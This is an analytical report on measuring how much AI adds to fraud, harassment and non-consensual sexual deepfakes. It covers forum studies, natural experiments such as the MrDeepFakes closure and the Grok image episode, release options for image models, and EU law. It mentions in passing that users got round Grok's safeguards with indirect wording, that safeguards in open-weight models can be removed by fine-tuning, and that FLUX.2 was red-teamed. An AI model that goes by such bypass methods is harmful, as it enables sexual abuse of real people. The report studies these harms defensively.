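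Extortion does not always require an image. In the survey that Hedrih describes, 0.3% of adults admitted to threatening to share an altered sexual image that did not exist. The 11% would not include a case in which an offender used AI to generate a profile picture of a fictitious girl or to translate messages, but obtained a real photograph of the victim.

There is very little evidence on other harassment. The FBI's 763 complaints don't measure how many people suffered AI-assisted harassment, because most victims of online abuse never contact the FBI, and nobody can tell from an insulting message whether a language model wrote it. One complaint may cover anything from a single cloned voice message to months of abuse from hundreds of accounts.

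The closest survey evidence is about a different offence, in which adults approach teenagers online for sexual talk or images. Of the Australian teenagers in the survey who had been approached this way, 8.6% said AI was involved. They made up about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed, or fewer than 20 people. The measure is also weak because it is harder for a teenager to recognise that an adult has used AI to sound younger than to recognise an altered picture.

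Umbach and colleagues report that over a third of image abuse victims in the survey of the UK, Australia and New Zealand said the abuse had led to harassment. If the image was an AI fake, that harassment may also be part of AI's marginal harm.

A better survey would ask a random sample of people about harassment and image abuse in the past year, without mentioning AI, and only then ask victims how the offender did it. Repeating the survey would show whether total abuse was rising along with the share that involved AI. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the yearly rate from 1% to 1.5%, each round would need about 7,750 people, roughly four times as many as took part in the Australian survey in 2026.

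## Replacing old offences or creating new ones

An offence counts as substitution if AI replaced another method of committing it, and as new offending if it would not have happened without AI. Both terms classify individual offences, so an experienced criminal can also be responsible for new offending. If ChatGPT lets a scammer who used to defraud ten people a year defraud 15, ten of those offences are substitution and five are new.

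Nobody can classify a single case with certainty, but over many cases substitution and new offending should produce different patterns.

| What to look at | If AI mostly replaces older methods | If AI mostly adds offences |
|---|---|---|
| All offences | The total follows its earlier trend | The total rises above that trend |
| Offences without AI | They fall as AI cases rise | They follow their earlier trend |
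| Offenders | Mostly people who already offended | Many beginners, or old offenders with more victims each |
| Victims | The same kinds of people as before | People whom offenders rarely targeted before |
| After a tool closes | Offenders use something else and the total hardly changes | The total falls |

Each of these signs can mislead on its own. For example, cases without AI fell between the two Australian surveys of teenagers, which looks like substitution but may have had other causes. New offenders also appear every year, with or without a new tool, because teenagers grow up and adults lose jobs.

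### Cybercrime forums since ChatGPT

Offenders discuss their methods on forums, where researchers can see whether AI has changed those methods. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched more than 100 million posts from underground forums for discussions of AI. They found 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025, analysed about 3,200 of them closely, and later added material up to July 2026.

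They found no major change in the structure of the hacking side of cybercrime. Beginners got little use out of AI-written code because they could not spot or correct its mistakes, and they still relied on ready-made scripts. Experienced programmers saved some time. Chatbots advertised as having no safeguards attracted many requests for free access but few reports of success, and the apparent developers of one admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". From January 2026, forum members widely adopted Anthropic's Claude for general programming, but newcomers still complained that they could not produce anything useful with it.

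AI made more difference to schemes that offenders had already automated, such as filling websites with text to earn advertising money, running fake social media accounts, and some romance scams. One member who sold sexual content under an invented identity described answering customers in a cloned voice and occasionally using a live deepfake on video calls.

Most of this looks like substitution, since the people and the schemes were there before. But harm can grow even if the schemes are organised as before. If every romance scammer on these forums used a text generator to handle 20% more victims, the harm would rise by about 20%. Hughes and colleagues studied what offenders talk about and did not count victims. Their data also end in July 2026, and more capable models have come out since.

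AI may even have prevented some of the older offences. Forum members who pose as women and charge for sexual conversation complained that potential customers now talk to chatbots instead, and that people have become more suspicious of strangers online. If they are right, the lost business reduces the harm AI adds. However, people whose scams are failing may blame AI when the cause is something else.

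### AI on a fraud forum

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, looked for the stage of a fraud at which offenders start using AI. They collected 373,024 posts and comments from nine communities on Dread, a discussion forum on the anonymity network Tor. They sorted the communities into six stages: hacking tools, stolen data, fraud techniques, forged identities, attacks on banks, and laundering. They searched the posts and comments for 32 AI-related terms, such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake".

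The search found 1,102 posts and comments that mentioned AI. The hacking community accounted for 62% of them, while the two final stages had only eight, three about attacks on banks and five about laundering. Those two stages make up less than 5% of all posts and comments, but they would still have had about 52 mentions if people there had mentioned AI as often as the forum average. Across the forum, the average number of mentions per month rose from 1.4 before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 afterwards. The first mention in the bank community came 18 months after the release, and the first in the laundering community came after 27 months.

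These counts show where people talk about AI, which may differ from where they use it. Somebody who translates a message with ChatGPT has little reason to mention it in a discussion of money laundering. The bank community also discusses banks' security checks and how to get past them, so the lack of AI talk there is weak evidence about scams that depend on long conversations with a victim. Sundriyal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether AI is of little use in the final stages, has not yet spread there, or is something operators prefer not to discuss.

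If AI really has done little for laundering, the limit that laundering places on a syndicate's income, described earlier, still applies.

### Who does not post on open forums

Anyone can join most of the forums that these researchers studied, so the results exclude invitation-only groups and organisations that train their own staff. The scam-compound workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT every day, but they had managers and playbooks, so they did not need to ask strangers for advice. Some offenders have probably also moved to private channels on Telegram or Discord.

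Offenders with a profitable method may also keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were working well, someone would be selling tools or guides for it, as happened with earlier innovations on these forums. That is a good argument about software that a beginner cannot build alone, but it is weaker for a habit like pasting a victim's message into ChatGPT and asking for a reply, since nobody would pay for instructions.

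The biggest gap in the evidence concerns new offenders. A teenager who uploads a classmate's photograph to a nudify service doesn't have to join a forum, learn any jargon or think of himself as a criminal. Forums attract people already interested in crime, so studies of them can readily detect substitution but are likely to miss people who began offending because AI made it easy. The lack of disruption on hacking forums is therefore very weak evidence about image abuse.

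### Did AI create the victims on 4chan?

The 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied attracts people who want fakes but cannot make them. Users post a photograph of somebody and ask volunteers to turn it into a sexual image. Of the 24,105 items the researchers collected there over 41 days, 55.8% showed people who are not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies.

AI may not have created these victims, because the earlier research drew heavily on the celebrity-only site MrDeepFakes. To separate the effect of the change in technology from that of the change of site, a researcher would need at least one of the two figures missing from this table.

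| | Earlier studies | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly a celebrity-only site | 4.7% | Unknown |
| 4chan request board | Unknown | 55.8% |

The share of fakes on the 4chan board that show private individuals has risen by only about six percentage points if it was already 50% when the board's volunteers used Photoshop, but by about 46 points if it was 10%. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that the board took requests for Photoshop work before AI. An outside archive has preserved old posts from the board, so it may be possible to classify requests from before 2022 and find the earlier share.

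Even that would give only the share of fakes that show private individuals, not the number. If volunteers made 1,000 fakes a year with Photoshop and 10,000 a year with AI, and half showed private individuals in both cases, the share would stay the same while the number rose from 500 to 5,000.

The measurement errors matter less than the change of site. Even if the celebrity classifier's 12% error rate in testing applied to the full collection, and every error labelled a celebrity as a private individual, private individuals would still account for about 44% of the material. The percentages count images and videos, not people. The 50 most popular celebrities accounted for 38% of the celebrity material, while each private individual appeared in only a few items, so private individuals probably make up more than 55.8% of the victims.

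The speed of production is better evidence that AI has added victims. The busiest volunteer posted 780 items in the 41 days, or 19 a day. If a convincing Photoshop fake takes half an hour, making that many by hand would have taken nine and a half hours every day, and Photoshop could not have produced the videos. Cui and colleagues also counted 16,876 requests, three quarters of them for fakes of people who are not celebrities, and could match only 22.6% to a reply. Their method relied on recognising the same face, so it missed some replies, but many requests clearly went unanswered. With so much unmet demand, a volunteer who works faster is likely to complete more fakes.

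This argument is qualitative. More people might have volunteered as Photoshop editors if AI had not been available, and some requesters would have gone elsewhere. The volunteers also influence who becomes a victim, since some accept only requests for images of private individuals. One asked requesters to give the woman's name and explain how they knew her.

### How a natural experiment works

A natural experiment, in which an event changes some people's access to a tool but not others', lets researchers measure new offending without guessing what each offender would have done otherwise. The simplest way to analyse one is difference-in-differences.

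Suppose the same nudify service is popular in countries A and B, and country A blocks it at the end of the year. Researchers run the same survey in both countries before and after the block to count victims of fake intimate images per 100,000 teenagers. The figures are invented.

| | Year before the block | Year after the block | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (service blocked) | 50 | 45 | –5 |
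| Country B (service still available) | 40 | 48 | +8 |

After the block, cases fell from 50 to 45 in country A, but rose by eight in country B, where nothing happened to the service. If cases in country A would also have risen by eight without the block, it would have had 58, so the block prevented 13 cases, not just the five suggested by country A's figures alone.

The result also separates new offending from substitution. Suppose offenders would have used the service in 30 of those 58 cases. The block prevented all 30 uses of the service, but the total was only 13 lower than it would have been, so offenders found another method in the other 17 cases. Those 17 cases are substitution, and the 13 are new offending that depended on this service.

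This estimate assumes that, without the block, cases would have changed by the same percentage in both countries. Cases in country B rose by 20%. If cases in country A would also have risen by 20%, they would have reached 60, so the block prevented 15. Researchers usually check whether cases in the two countries followed similar trends in earlier years. Similar trends make the assumption more credible but can't prove it.

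The comparison also fails if the event affects both countries. Suppose the service's owners respond to the block by advertising more in country B, which causes three of the eight extra cases there. The normal rise is then only five, and the block prevented ten cases, not the estimated 13. The estimate is too high because some of the abuse moved into the comparison group.

Closing a tool can have less effect than introducing it did. A student might make his first fake because an app made it easy, then switch to a rival app when the first one closes. The closure prevents nothing, even though he might never have started without the first app. If a closure has no effect, the tool's marginal harm is now close to zero, but the tool may still have created offenders earlier.

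### What happened after MrDeepFakes closed

MrDeepFakes shut down on 5 May 2025, saying that an important service provider had withdrawn. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the two events as one shock because they came too close together to separate. They then examined what happened on 4chan and two other sites, which they do not name.

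The researchers used synthetic control, a method related to difference-in-differences. No single section of these sites matched the section for fakes well, so they combined several other pornographic sections, weighted so that the mixture closely followed the fakes section before the shock. They used this mixture to estimate what would have happened without the shock. To see how unusual a gap between the fakes section and the mixture was, they repeated the analysis for the other sections as if the shock had hit those instead.

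| Site and section | Average change in posts per week | Rank among the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, request board | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Site A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Site B, AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Site B, fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Site B, celebrities | –65 | 8th of 48 |

Compared with their estimates, three sections grew by an unusual amount and none shrank by an unusual amount. On Site A, about 111 more people a week than expected began posting or returned after at least two months away. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity mostly moved to other sites. As a precedent, MrDeepFakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake group in 2018.

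The study is good evidence that the closure and the new law did not reduce the posting of fakes on these three sites, but weaker evidence that they caused the increase. Posting on Site A had begun to diverge from its estimate in mid-March, well before the House vote. The researchers suggest that users may have been anticipating the American law or reacting to a British one whose duties took effect that month. An outage took all of 4chan down from 14 to 25 April, so users were still returning when the House voted. A result would also rank first among ten tests by chance one time in ten.

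The size of the increase is another reason for doubt. The study counts 48,734 posts on MrDeepFakes in its whole existence, or fewer than 200 a week. Even if the site was busier towards the end, its users can hardly account for 737 extra posts a week on one site and 3,294 on another, although the 4chan figure includes every comment in a discussion. Something else was probably increasing the number of fakes. A better image or video generator would increase fakes without affecting ordinary pornography, and the comparison sections would then underestimate how much the fakes sections would have grown anyway.

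The figures for Site B are also hard to interpret. Its "AI-generated" section can include pictures of people who do not exist. The two sections more likely to show real people, "fakes" and "celebrities", did not change significantly.

To find out whether the total amount of abuse fell, researchers would have to subtract the activity lost when MrDeepFakes closed from the activity gained everywhere else, including in private groups. They would also need to count the victims and find out who they are. Site A's rules allow only adults with some public profile as targets. On 4chan, most requests seemed to concern private individuals, whom users often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. MrDeepFakes allowed only celebrities as targets and 4chan had no such rule, so if users did move there, the closure may have put some private individuals at greater risk.

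The study followed the sites until September 2025, only four months after the Take It Down Act became law, so it mostly measures reactions to the prospect of enforcement. It cannot show whether the seizure of two deepfake sites' domain names in June 2026 had more effect.

Studies of other kinds of site closure have found similar problems. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research on two large American sex advertising websites that closed in 2018, around the time of a new law against sex trafficking. Within months, advertising and visits rose on foreign sites beyond the law's reach.

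### Grok's three million images

In December 2025, xAI gave Grok the ability to edit photographs on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok then produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The Telegram bot mentioned earlier had made just over 100,000 images by 2020. At roughly 270,000 images a day, Grok would have matched that total in about nine hours.

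Most of the 3 million images would probably not have been made in those 11 days if people had only had manual tools such as Photoshop. The increase is less clear if the baseline includes existing nudify services, because some of the same users could have used those instead. The number of new victims is also unknown, since users could ask for many versions of one photograph.

The way people used Grok suggests that many would not have bothered with a separate nudify service. Fontana and colleagues found that users often asked for small changes, such as more revealing clothes, a different pose or a swimsuit. About 60% of the abusive conversations involved making the person's clothes more revealing, while 42% involved removing clothes or increasing nudity. Somebody who replies to a woman's post with a request like this may be acting on impulse, or may want her and her followers to see the result,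 which a private nudify service would not show them.

After a public outcry, xAI restricted image generation, including by limiting it to paying users. The restrictions could have been a valuable natural experiment, but no causal study of them seems to have appeared yet. Fontana and colleagues began collecting data on 19 February 2026, after the peak, and found abusive images throughout the following five weeks. The restrictions had not ended the abuse, but without earlier data the researchers could not tell how much the abuse had fallen as a result.

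The 3 million cannot serve as the missing earlier figure because it is an estimate for the whole of X, whereas Fontana and colleagues measured a share within a sample. The two projects may also have defined a sexualised image differently. In a smaller audit of 43 incidents, which Fontana and colleagues cite, Lefkowitz found that users got round the safeguards with indirect wording. This shows one way the restrictions could fail, but not how often they did.

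Researchers with access to X's records could count abusive images and the people in them for each day before and after the restrictions. They would also have to look for abuse that moved elsewhere. A jump in requests on 4chan in the same week that Grok began to refuse them would suggest substitution. Cui and colleagues found users of the board sharing links to Grok, but their data start on 27 January 2026 and miss the earlier weeks. A restriction that applied in only some countries would be more informative, because the unaffected countries could serve as the comparison group.

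### ChatGPT's release as a shock to phishing

The sudden release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is helpful for a natural experiment, but it reached scammers in many countries at about the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luu and Samuel that found more reports of abusive internet addresses and cryptocurrency scams after the release than before. But other things that affect these reports, such as cryptocurrency prices, also changed.

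Comparing phishing losses across languages could help show whether ChatGPT added victims. Scammers could already get fluent English from staff or templates, but presumably had more trouble with languages such as Finnish. If losses rose by 20% in English and 50% in Finnish after ChatGPT's release, the 30-point gap would be evidence that better writing had added victims. The comparison would still miss any increase that ChatGPT caused in both languages. The gap could also come from better translation software or a new gang targeting Finland.

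### A propaganda site before and after AI

Researchers can also track one group of offenders before and after it adopts AI. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generative propaganda* with DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. Propaganda is a different harm from fraud or image abuse, but the study measured both the quantity and the quality of one operation's output, which few studies of fraud or image abuse do.

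The site's operators used to copy articles from other outlets almost word for word. On 20 September 2023, they began rewriting them with a language model. The researchers could date the change because the copied text disappeared and some articles contained stray notes from the model. They collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and compared those published before and after the change.

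After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. It also covered a wider range of subjects, partly because the model could translate Russian sources and give mainstream articles the slant the operators wanted. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. In the formula for total harm, N rose and p stayed roughly the same. Without the experiment, a critic could have argued that the operators were just producing more articles of lower quality.

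The site had published much less in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues compared the AI period with the busier months before that. Using the quiet months as the baseline would have made the increase look even larger. A lull just before a new tool arrives is a common source of error in before-and-after studies, because output might have recovered without the tool.

The study has no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that other changes inside the operation may have contributed. The operators might have hired more people or received a larger budget at the same time. This is a serious possibility because copying an article takes very little work, so it isn't obvious that rewriting with AI would save labour. AI may still have saved time in choosing the articles, since the leaked notes show that the model also scored them for importance. The Hamas attack on Israel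 came less than three weeks after the switch, so some of the extra articles may also reflect a busier period for news.

Researchers could apply the design to fraud if police seized a syndicate's records. Suppose one team started using ChatGPT in March and another in September, and the records showed messages, victims and payments for each month. Between March and September, the second team would be the comparison group for the first. If the first team's monthly victims rose from 20 to 30 while the second team's rose from 20 to 24, AI would have added about six victims a month. The researchers would have to check that the first team had not taken those victims from the second.

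## Using the estimate to decide on a release

A developer that has finished an image editor has at least four options. It can withhold the editor, host it with safeguards, publish the weights with safeguards trained into the model, or publish the weights without safeguards. To compare these options, it needs an estimate of the marginal harm of each.

| Option | Who could misuse the editor | What the developer can do if the harm is worse than expected |
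|---|---|---|
| Withhold it | Nobody outside the company, barring theft | Keep withholding it |
| Host it with safeguards | People who get round the safeguards | Tighten the safeguards, close accounts or shut the service |
| Publish weights with safeguards | People who can remove the safeguards, and anyone who downloads their altered copies | Improve the next version |
| Publish weights without safeguards | Anyone who can run the model | Improve the next version |

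Benefits need the same baseline as harms, so a developer that counts only the additional victims should also count only the additional satisfied customers. If illustrators can already do almost everything with rival models, the new editor adds little benefit for the same reason that it adds little harm. NTIA likewise defines the marginal benefits of open weights in the same way as their marginal risks.

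### An example in which the best option changes

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the developer does not know how many more people would become victims each year if it published the weights without safeguards. Its analysts think 20, 200 and 600 are equally likely. They expect safeguarded weights to lead to half as many victims, and a hosted editor to a tenth as many. Honest users would gain $4 million a year from a hosted editor, $9 million from safeguarded weights and $10 million from weights without safeguards. The analysts count each victim as $50,000 of harm.

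The table gives the benefit minus the harm, in millions of dollars a year.

| Option | If 20 victims | If 200 victims | If 600 victims | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Host with safeguards | 3.9 | 3.0 | **1.0** | **2.6** |
| Weights with safeguards | 8.5 | **4.0** | –6.0 | 2.2 |
| Weights without safeguards | **9.0** | 0 | –20.0 | –3.7 |

The best option is different under each of the three estimates. It changes at 40 victims and again at 250, and above 800 the developer should withhold the editor altogether. If the developer has to decide without more information, it should choose hosting, which has the highest average.

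Better data would be worth about $2 million a year. A developer that knew the true figure would pick the best option in each column and average $4.7 million, compared with $2.6 million from hosting. Most of the gain comes from finding out whether the figure is 600. A study that could do only that, without distinguishing 20 from 200, would still raise the average to $4.5 million. It could also be smaller, because a survey needs far fewer people to detect a large increase than a small one.

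The developer could also host the editor first and decide about the weights later. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines, suggests considering this order. Over five years, hosting throughout would be worth about $13 million, and publishing safeguarded weights at once about $11 million. Hosting for one year, learning the true figure and then choosing the best option would be worth about $21 million. In practice a year of hosting would not reveal everything, because the developer could count requests for sexual images of real people but not the people who would only make such images in private on their own computers.

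The $50,000 is the most questionable number in the example. At $100,000 per victim, the best option would be hosting if the figure is 200 and withholding the editor if it is 600. The average also doesn't show who gains and who loses, and many of the victims would be women and girls who never used the editor.

### The argument that similar models already exist

Developers can avoid this whole calculation if they can show that their release adds nothing. The argument runs as follows:

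1. A model already in circulation can make images as harmful as the new model's.
2. Everyone who would misuse the new model could use the existing one just as easily.
3. The existing model will stay in circulation whatever this developer does.
4. So every offence committed with the new model would have happened anyway.
5. The release therefore adds no harm, and safeguards on it would prevent none.

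Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it. Its logic is sound, though, and its conclusion may be nearly true when a release adds one more copy to a crowded market. For any particular release, the conclusion depends on whether the premises are true.

A developer should compare its model with existing ones on the abilities that abuse requires, not on general rankings. A developer that advertises its model as the best available can hardly also claim that existing models are just as good, but the improvement has to be useful to an offender. Spelling words correctly on shop signs does not make a generator's fake nudes more harmful, while being able to animate a single photograph might.

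A new model that is no better than existing ones can still add offenders if it is easier to use. According to Kamachee and colleagues, people who misused Stable Diffusion in its first weeks mostly made images of celebrities. Then a new method let users teach the model a person's appearance from three to five pictures, and volunteers built simpler interfaces. Private individuals with a few photographs online became possible targets, even though the underlying model had not changed. If 300 people would misuse a model they had to install themselves, and 1,000 would misuse an equally good one in a phone app, the app adds 700 offenders.

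The claim that safeguards are pointless also assumes that the older model remains good enough. An offender blocked by the new model's safeguards can go back to the old model today. In three years the old model may look dated, and if every later release has had effective safeguards, the offender will have nothing newer to use.

Many developers argue that releasing their model would add no harm because rivals will release equivalent ones anyway. Suppose three companies finish equivalent video generators in the same month, and any one release would lead to 300 victims a year. Each expects the others to publish, so it counts its own contribution as zero and publishes. Each forecast turns out to be correct, but only because all three companies reasoned the same way.

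A company in this position should estimate how likely the rival release is and when it would come. If there is an 80% chance that a rival will publish immediately and a 20% chance that none ever will, the company's release adds 60 expected victims a year (20% of 300). If a rival is certain to publish but will need another year, the release adds a year of harm, or 300 victims. The company's decision may also influence its rivals. Kamachee and colleagues argue that early releases shape what users expect and what other developers build.

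### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI introduced the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and kept it on its own servers. Kamachee and colleagues list the safeguards OpenAI reported: removing explicit pictures from the training data, blocking explicit requests and the names of celebrities, checking the finished images, and suspending suspicious users. Four months later, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion. It had trained the model on a loosely filtered collection of web images that included pornography and child sexual abuse material. The release came with a licence that Stability AI could not enforce and a filter that users could switch off.

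Researchers later got some explicit images out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no case in which people successfully used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people. Altered versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for making such images.

The two models differed in both openness and training data, so this comparison cannot show which mattered more. Evidence against Stable Diffusion is also easier to find, because people share altered versions of it in public, while OpenAI owns the records of what users asked DALL-E 2 to do.

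Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, helps separate the two factors. Stability AI again published the weights but filtered adult material out of the training data. Users complained that the model was useless for generating nudity. On a popular model-sharing site, Kamachee and colleagues found at least 179,345 search results for sexual images made with the 1.x versions, about 1,400 times as many as the 128 for the 2.x versions.

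That ratio greatly exaggerates the effect of the filter, because the 2.x versions were unpopular for every purpose. The researchers' figures imply that the site also had about 80 times as many non-sexual adaptations of 1.x as of 2.x. A fairer measure is the number of sexual adaptations for each non-sexual one, which was 0.49 for 1.x and 0.20 for 2.x. By this measure, sexual adaptations were about two and a half times as common for the unfiltered 1.x versions. But this may understate the filter's effect if the filter drove away people who wanted to make both kinds of image.

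Grok, whose safeguards failed on a large scale, supplies the missing combination of hosting and weak safeguards.

| | Stronger safeguards | Weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted | DALL-E 2: no known large-scale abuse of this kind | Grok: large-scale abuse |
| Open weights | Stable Diffusion 2.0: relatively little sexual use | Stable Diffusion 1.x: widespread abuse |

The pattern across these four products suggests that safeguards matter whether or not a developer publishes the weights, although products from different years are not a controlled experiment. NTIA's *Societal Risks and Well-Being* gives another example of a hosted model that failed to prevent abuse, the one used to make the sexual fakes of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024. NTIA still judged that open-weight models produced most such material, and that they added risk beyond both hosted models and older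 technology. It based this on the volume and speed they allow, and acknowledged that precise estimates were hard to produce.

Stable Diffusion 2.0 also gives the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument some support, because people who wanted sexual images could keep using the earlier versions. The filter kept the new model from adding much harm but could not undo the harm from those versions.

### A few video models behind most of the sexual content

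Kamachee and colleagues looked for the same pattern in video. In October 2025 they counted search results for ten popular families of open-weight video generators on Reddit and on the model-sharing site. Alibaba's Wan 2.x ranked first or second for sexual content in every count.

| Where they searched | Wan's share of sexual results | Wan's share of other results |
|---|---|---|
| Six Reddit forums | 40% | 16% |
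| Adapted models on the sharing site and an archive of it | 62% | 41% |
| Videos on the sharing site | 94% | 91% |

On Reddit, Wan and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion accounted for 86% of the sexual results. On the sharing site, however, Wan's share of ordinary videos was almost as large as its dominant share of sexual ones, so the latter mainly reflects its popularity. The percentages also cover only the ten open-weight model families, and they count all sexual content, most of which may not depict real people.

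With such concentration, a few companies' decisions affect most users. Wan's marginal harm is still unknown because it depends on how much worse or less convenient the next-best open model was, and the search results do not include that comparison.

Alibaba reported filtering inappropriate material from Wan's training data, but gave no details. Kamachee and colleagues found that none of the ten developers reported testing whether users could restore a model's ability to generate sexual content by fine-tuning it. The researchers asked all ten for more information and received one brief reply.

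### Whether imperfect obstacles prevent harm

A determined person can get past almost any safeguard on an open-weight model, but Kamachee and colleagues argue that most people are not that determined. They compare the problem to online piracy, where studies found that removing pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though people could still find the files by searching longer. They expect such obstacles to work particularly well against fake nudes because many offenders are minors.

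The comparison has limits. Someone who cannot find a pirated film can pay for it, and the studies measured those payments. A teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no lawful alternative, so he might give up more readily than a film fan, or search harder. After MrDeepFakes closed, much of the activity seems to have moved to other sites, which suggests that committed users search harder. But the site's members had joined a community devoted to fakes, so their behavior is weak evidence of what a teenager acting on impulse would do.

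Better obstacles to misuse are also becoming available. Kamachee and colleagues cite an experiment in which a method for removing a trained model's ability to generate sexual images withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on explicit images, while the model could still learn from harmless ones. Most methods of this kind are easier to undo.

### Black Forest Labs' test results

Black Forest Labs, which publishes open-weight image generators, describes its safeguards in unusual detail in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026). The company says it filtered nudity and known abuse material out of the training data for its FLUX.2 models, then trained the finished models not to produce intimate images of real people or sexual images of children. It hired an outside firm, Cinder, to attack five FLUX.2 models and several rivals with about 3,800 prompts, and people classified the results.

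The company claims that its models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. It also claims that the extra training removed 77% to 98% of the vulnerabilities in earlier versions, and that ordinary moderation could remove nearly all the rest.

The company tested rival models to judge the marginal risk of releasing its own, and few developers publish such a comparison for image abuse. But it shows its results relative to the worst model tested, so their practical meaning depends on how often that model produced forbidden images. If the worst model produced one for 50% of prompts, a model with a tenth of that rate would produce one for 5%, and a person who tried 20 independent prompts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one. If the worst model's rate was 5%, that chance would be about 10%.

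The evaluation also did not test whether users could undo the safeguards by fine-tuning. Black Forest Labs acknowledges this and says it expects the safeguards to make such fine-tuning harder. The missing test is the most important gap in the results, because altered versions have caused much of the harm from earlier open-weight models. The claim about moderation applies only where someone chooses to moderate, and a person running the model at home will not.

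### The case for publishing weights

Supporters of open release argue that it can make AI safer. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. Participants argued that outsiders can examine an open model and build safeguards that suit their own language and culture. A business that runs its own copy also avoids unexpected changes by the developer. The report draws on computer security, where many specialists believe that freely available tools have helped defenders more than attackers.

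NTIA adds that open weights let small companies, artists and scientists adapt models they could not afford to build. Open weights also let an organisation process sensitive records without sending them to an outside company. Kamachee and colleagues criticise particular releases but do not think open-weight models are harmful on balance. They say such models help prevent a few companies from controlling AI.

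The comparison with software security is weaker for image abuse. A program that finds flaws in software helps the owner fix them, but a victim gains almost nothing from access to the generator that produced a fake of her. Researchers may use the generator to train a detector. Most of the other benefits of releasing weights do not require a model that can make sexual images of real people. They are good reasons to release weights with safeguards instead of only hosting the model, but they give little reason to leave the safeguards out.

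### The objection that consent should not depend on an estimate

Some people reject weighing benefits against victims at all. A woman has a right not to appear in sexual images without her consent, and a child cannot consent at all. On this view, a company that sells a tool for violating these rights does wrong even if its customers would otherwise have used a competitor's. The victim should not have to show that her case raised the national total, and no amount of convenience for illustrators can make up for the harm to her.

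The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which bans such tools, takes this approach. Its introductory clauses describe non-consensual intimate material as a form of sexual violence and base the ban on dignity, autonomy and private life. They weigh the ban against freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, but do not address how many offences would have happened anyway.

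The objection is convincing for a nudify service, which has hardly any purpose other than violating people's rights. It is harder to apply to a general image editor, because rejecting every product that makes such violations possible would also mean rejecting Photoshop and cameras. A release decision therefore requires some judgement about the product's purpose, its likely misuse and what precautions are reasonable.

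Estimates are also necessary because the authorities cannot pursue every violation at once. Suppose a regulator has the staff for one case this year. It could close a nudify service that has 10,000 victims a year, but 90% of the abuse would move to other services, so the closure would spare 1,000 people. Or it could make a social network remove an editing feature that has 3,000 victims. Half of them are targeted by people who would not bother to look for another tool, so removing the feature would spare 1,500. Even a regulator that cares only about rights should take on the social network first, because that would prevent more violations, although the nudify service would remain illegal.

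Ranking by numbers alone could leave a small group, such as young children, permanently at the bottom of the list. A regulator can avoid this by giving severe cases more weight or reserving some staff for them.

### How guidance, company rules and laws differ

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidelines cover intimate images and child sexual abuse material, but only the risk that a model adds. They recommend comparing a new model with the tools that offenders already have. However, they cover only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the models most closely associated with image abuse, has 860 million. The guidelines also have detailed appendices on biological, chemical and cyber misuse, but none on image abuse.

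Most company frameworks, including the 2026 one from Concordia AI and Z.AI discussed earlier, set no detailed limits for image abuse. A model could therefore satisfy every threshold in such a framework and still work very well as a nudify tool, unless its developer runs separate tests, as Black Forest Labs did.

Recent laws do not require an estimate of marginal harm. Kamachee and colleagues cite an Arkansas law of April 2025 that lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake, if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. The European ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a provider breaks the law if the system is intended to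 produce such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

A provider would gain little under the European Union's law by showing that rivals offer the same thing, because the law's introductory clauses compare a system's safeguards with the state of the art. The relevant competitor is therefore the most careful one. A developer looks worse under this test when its rivals improve their safeguards, whereas a marginal risk comparison makes it look better when they are careless.

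The ban does not apply to realistic pictures that leave the intimate parts covered, so many of the swimsuit edits people requested from Grok would fall outside it. It is unclear whether adding a small file to an open-weight model counts as a significant modification. The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The digital-rights group EDRi accepts that the harm is serious, but its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) objects that legislators rushed the ban and bypassed the existing procedure for adding one. It also points out that companies can still export systems illegal within the EU.

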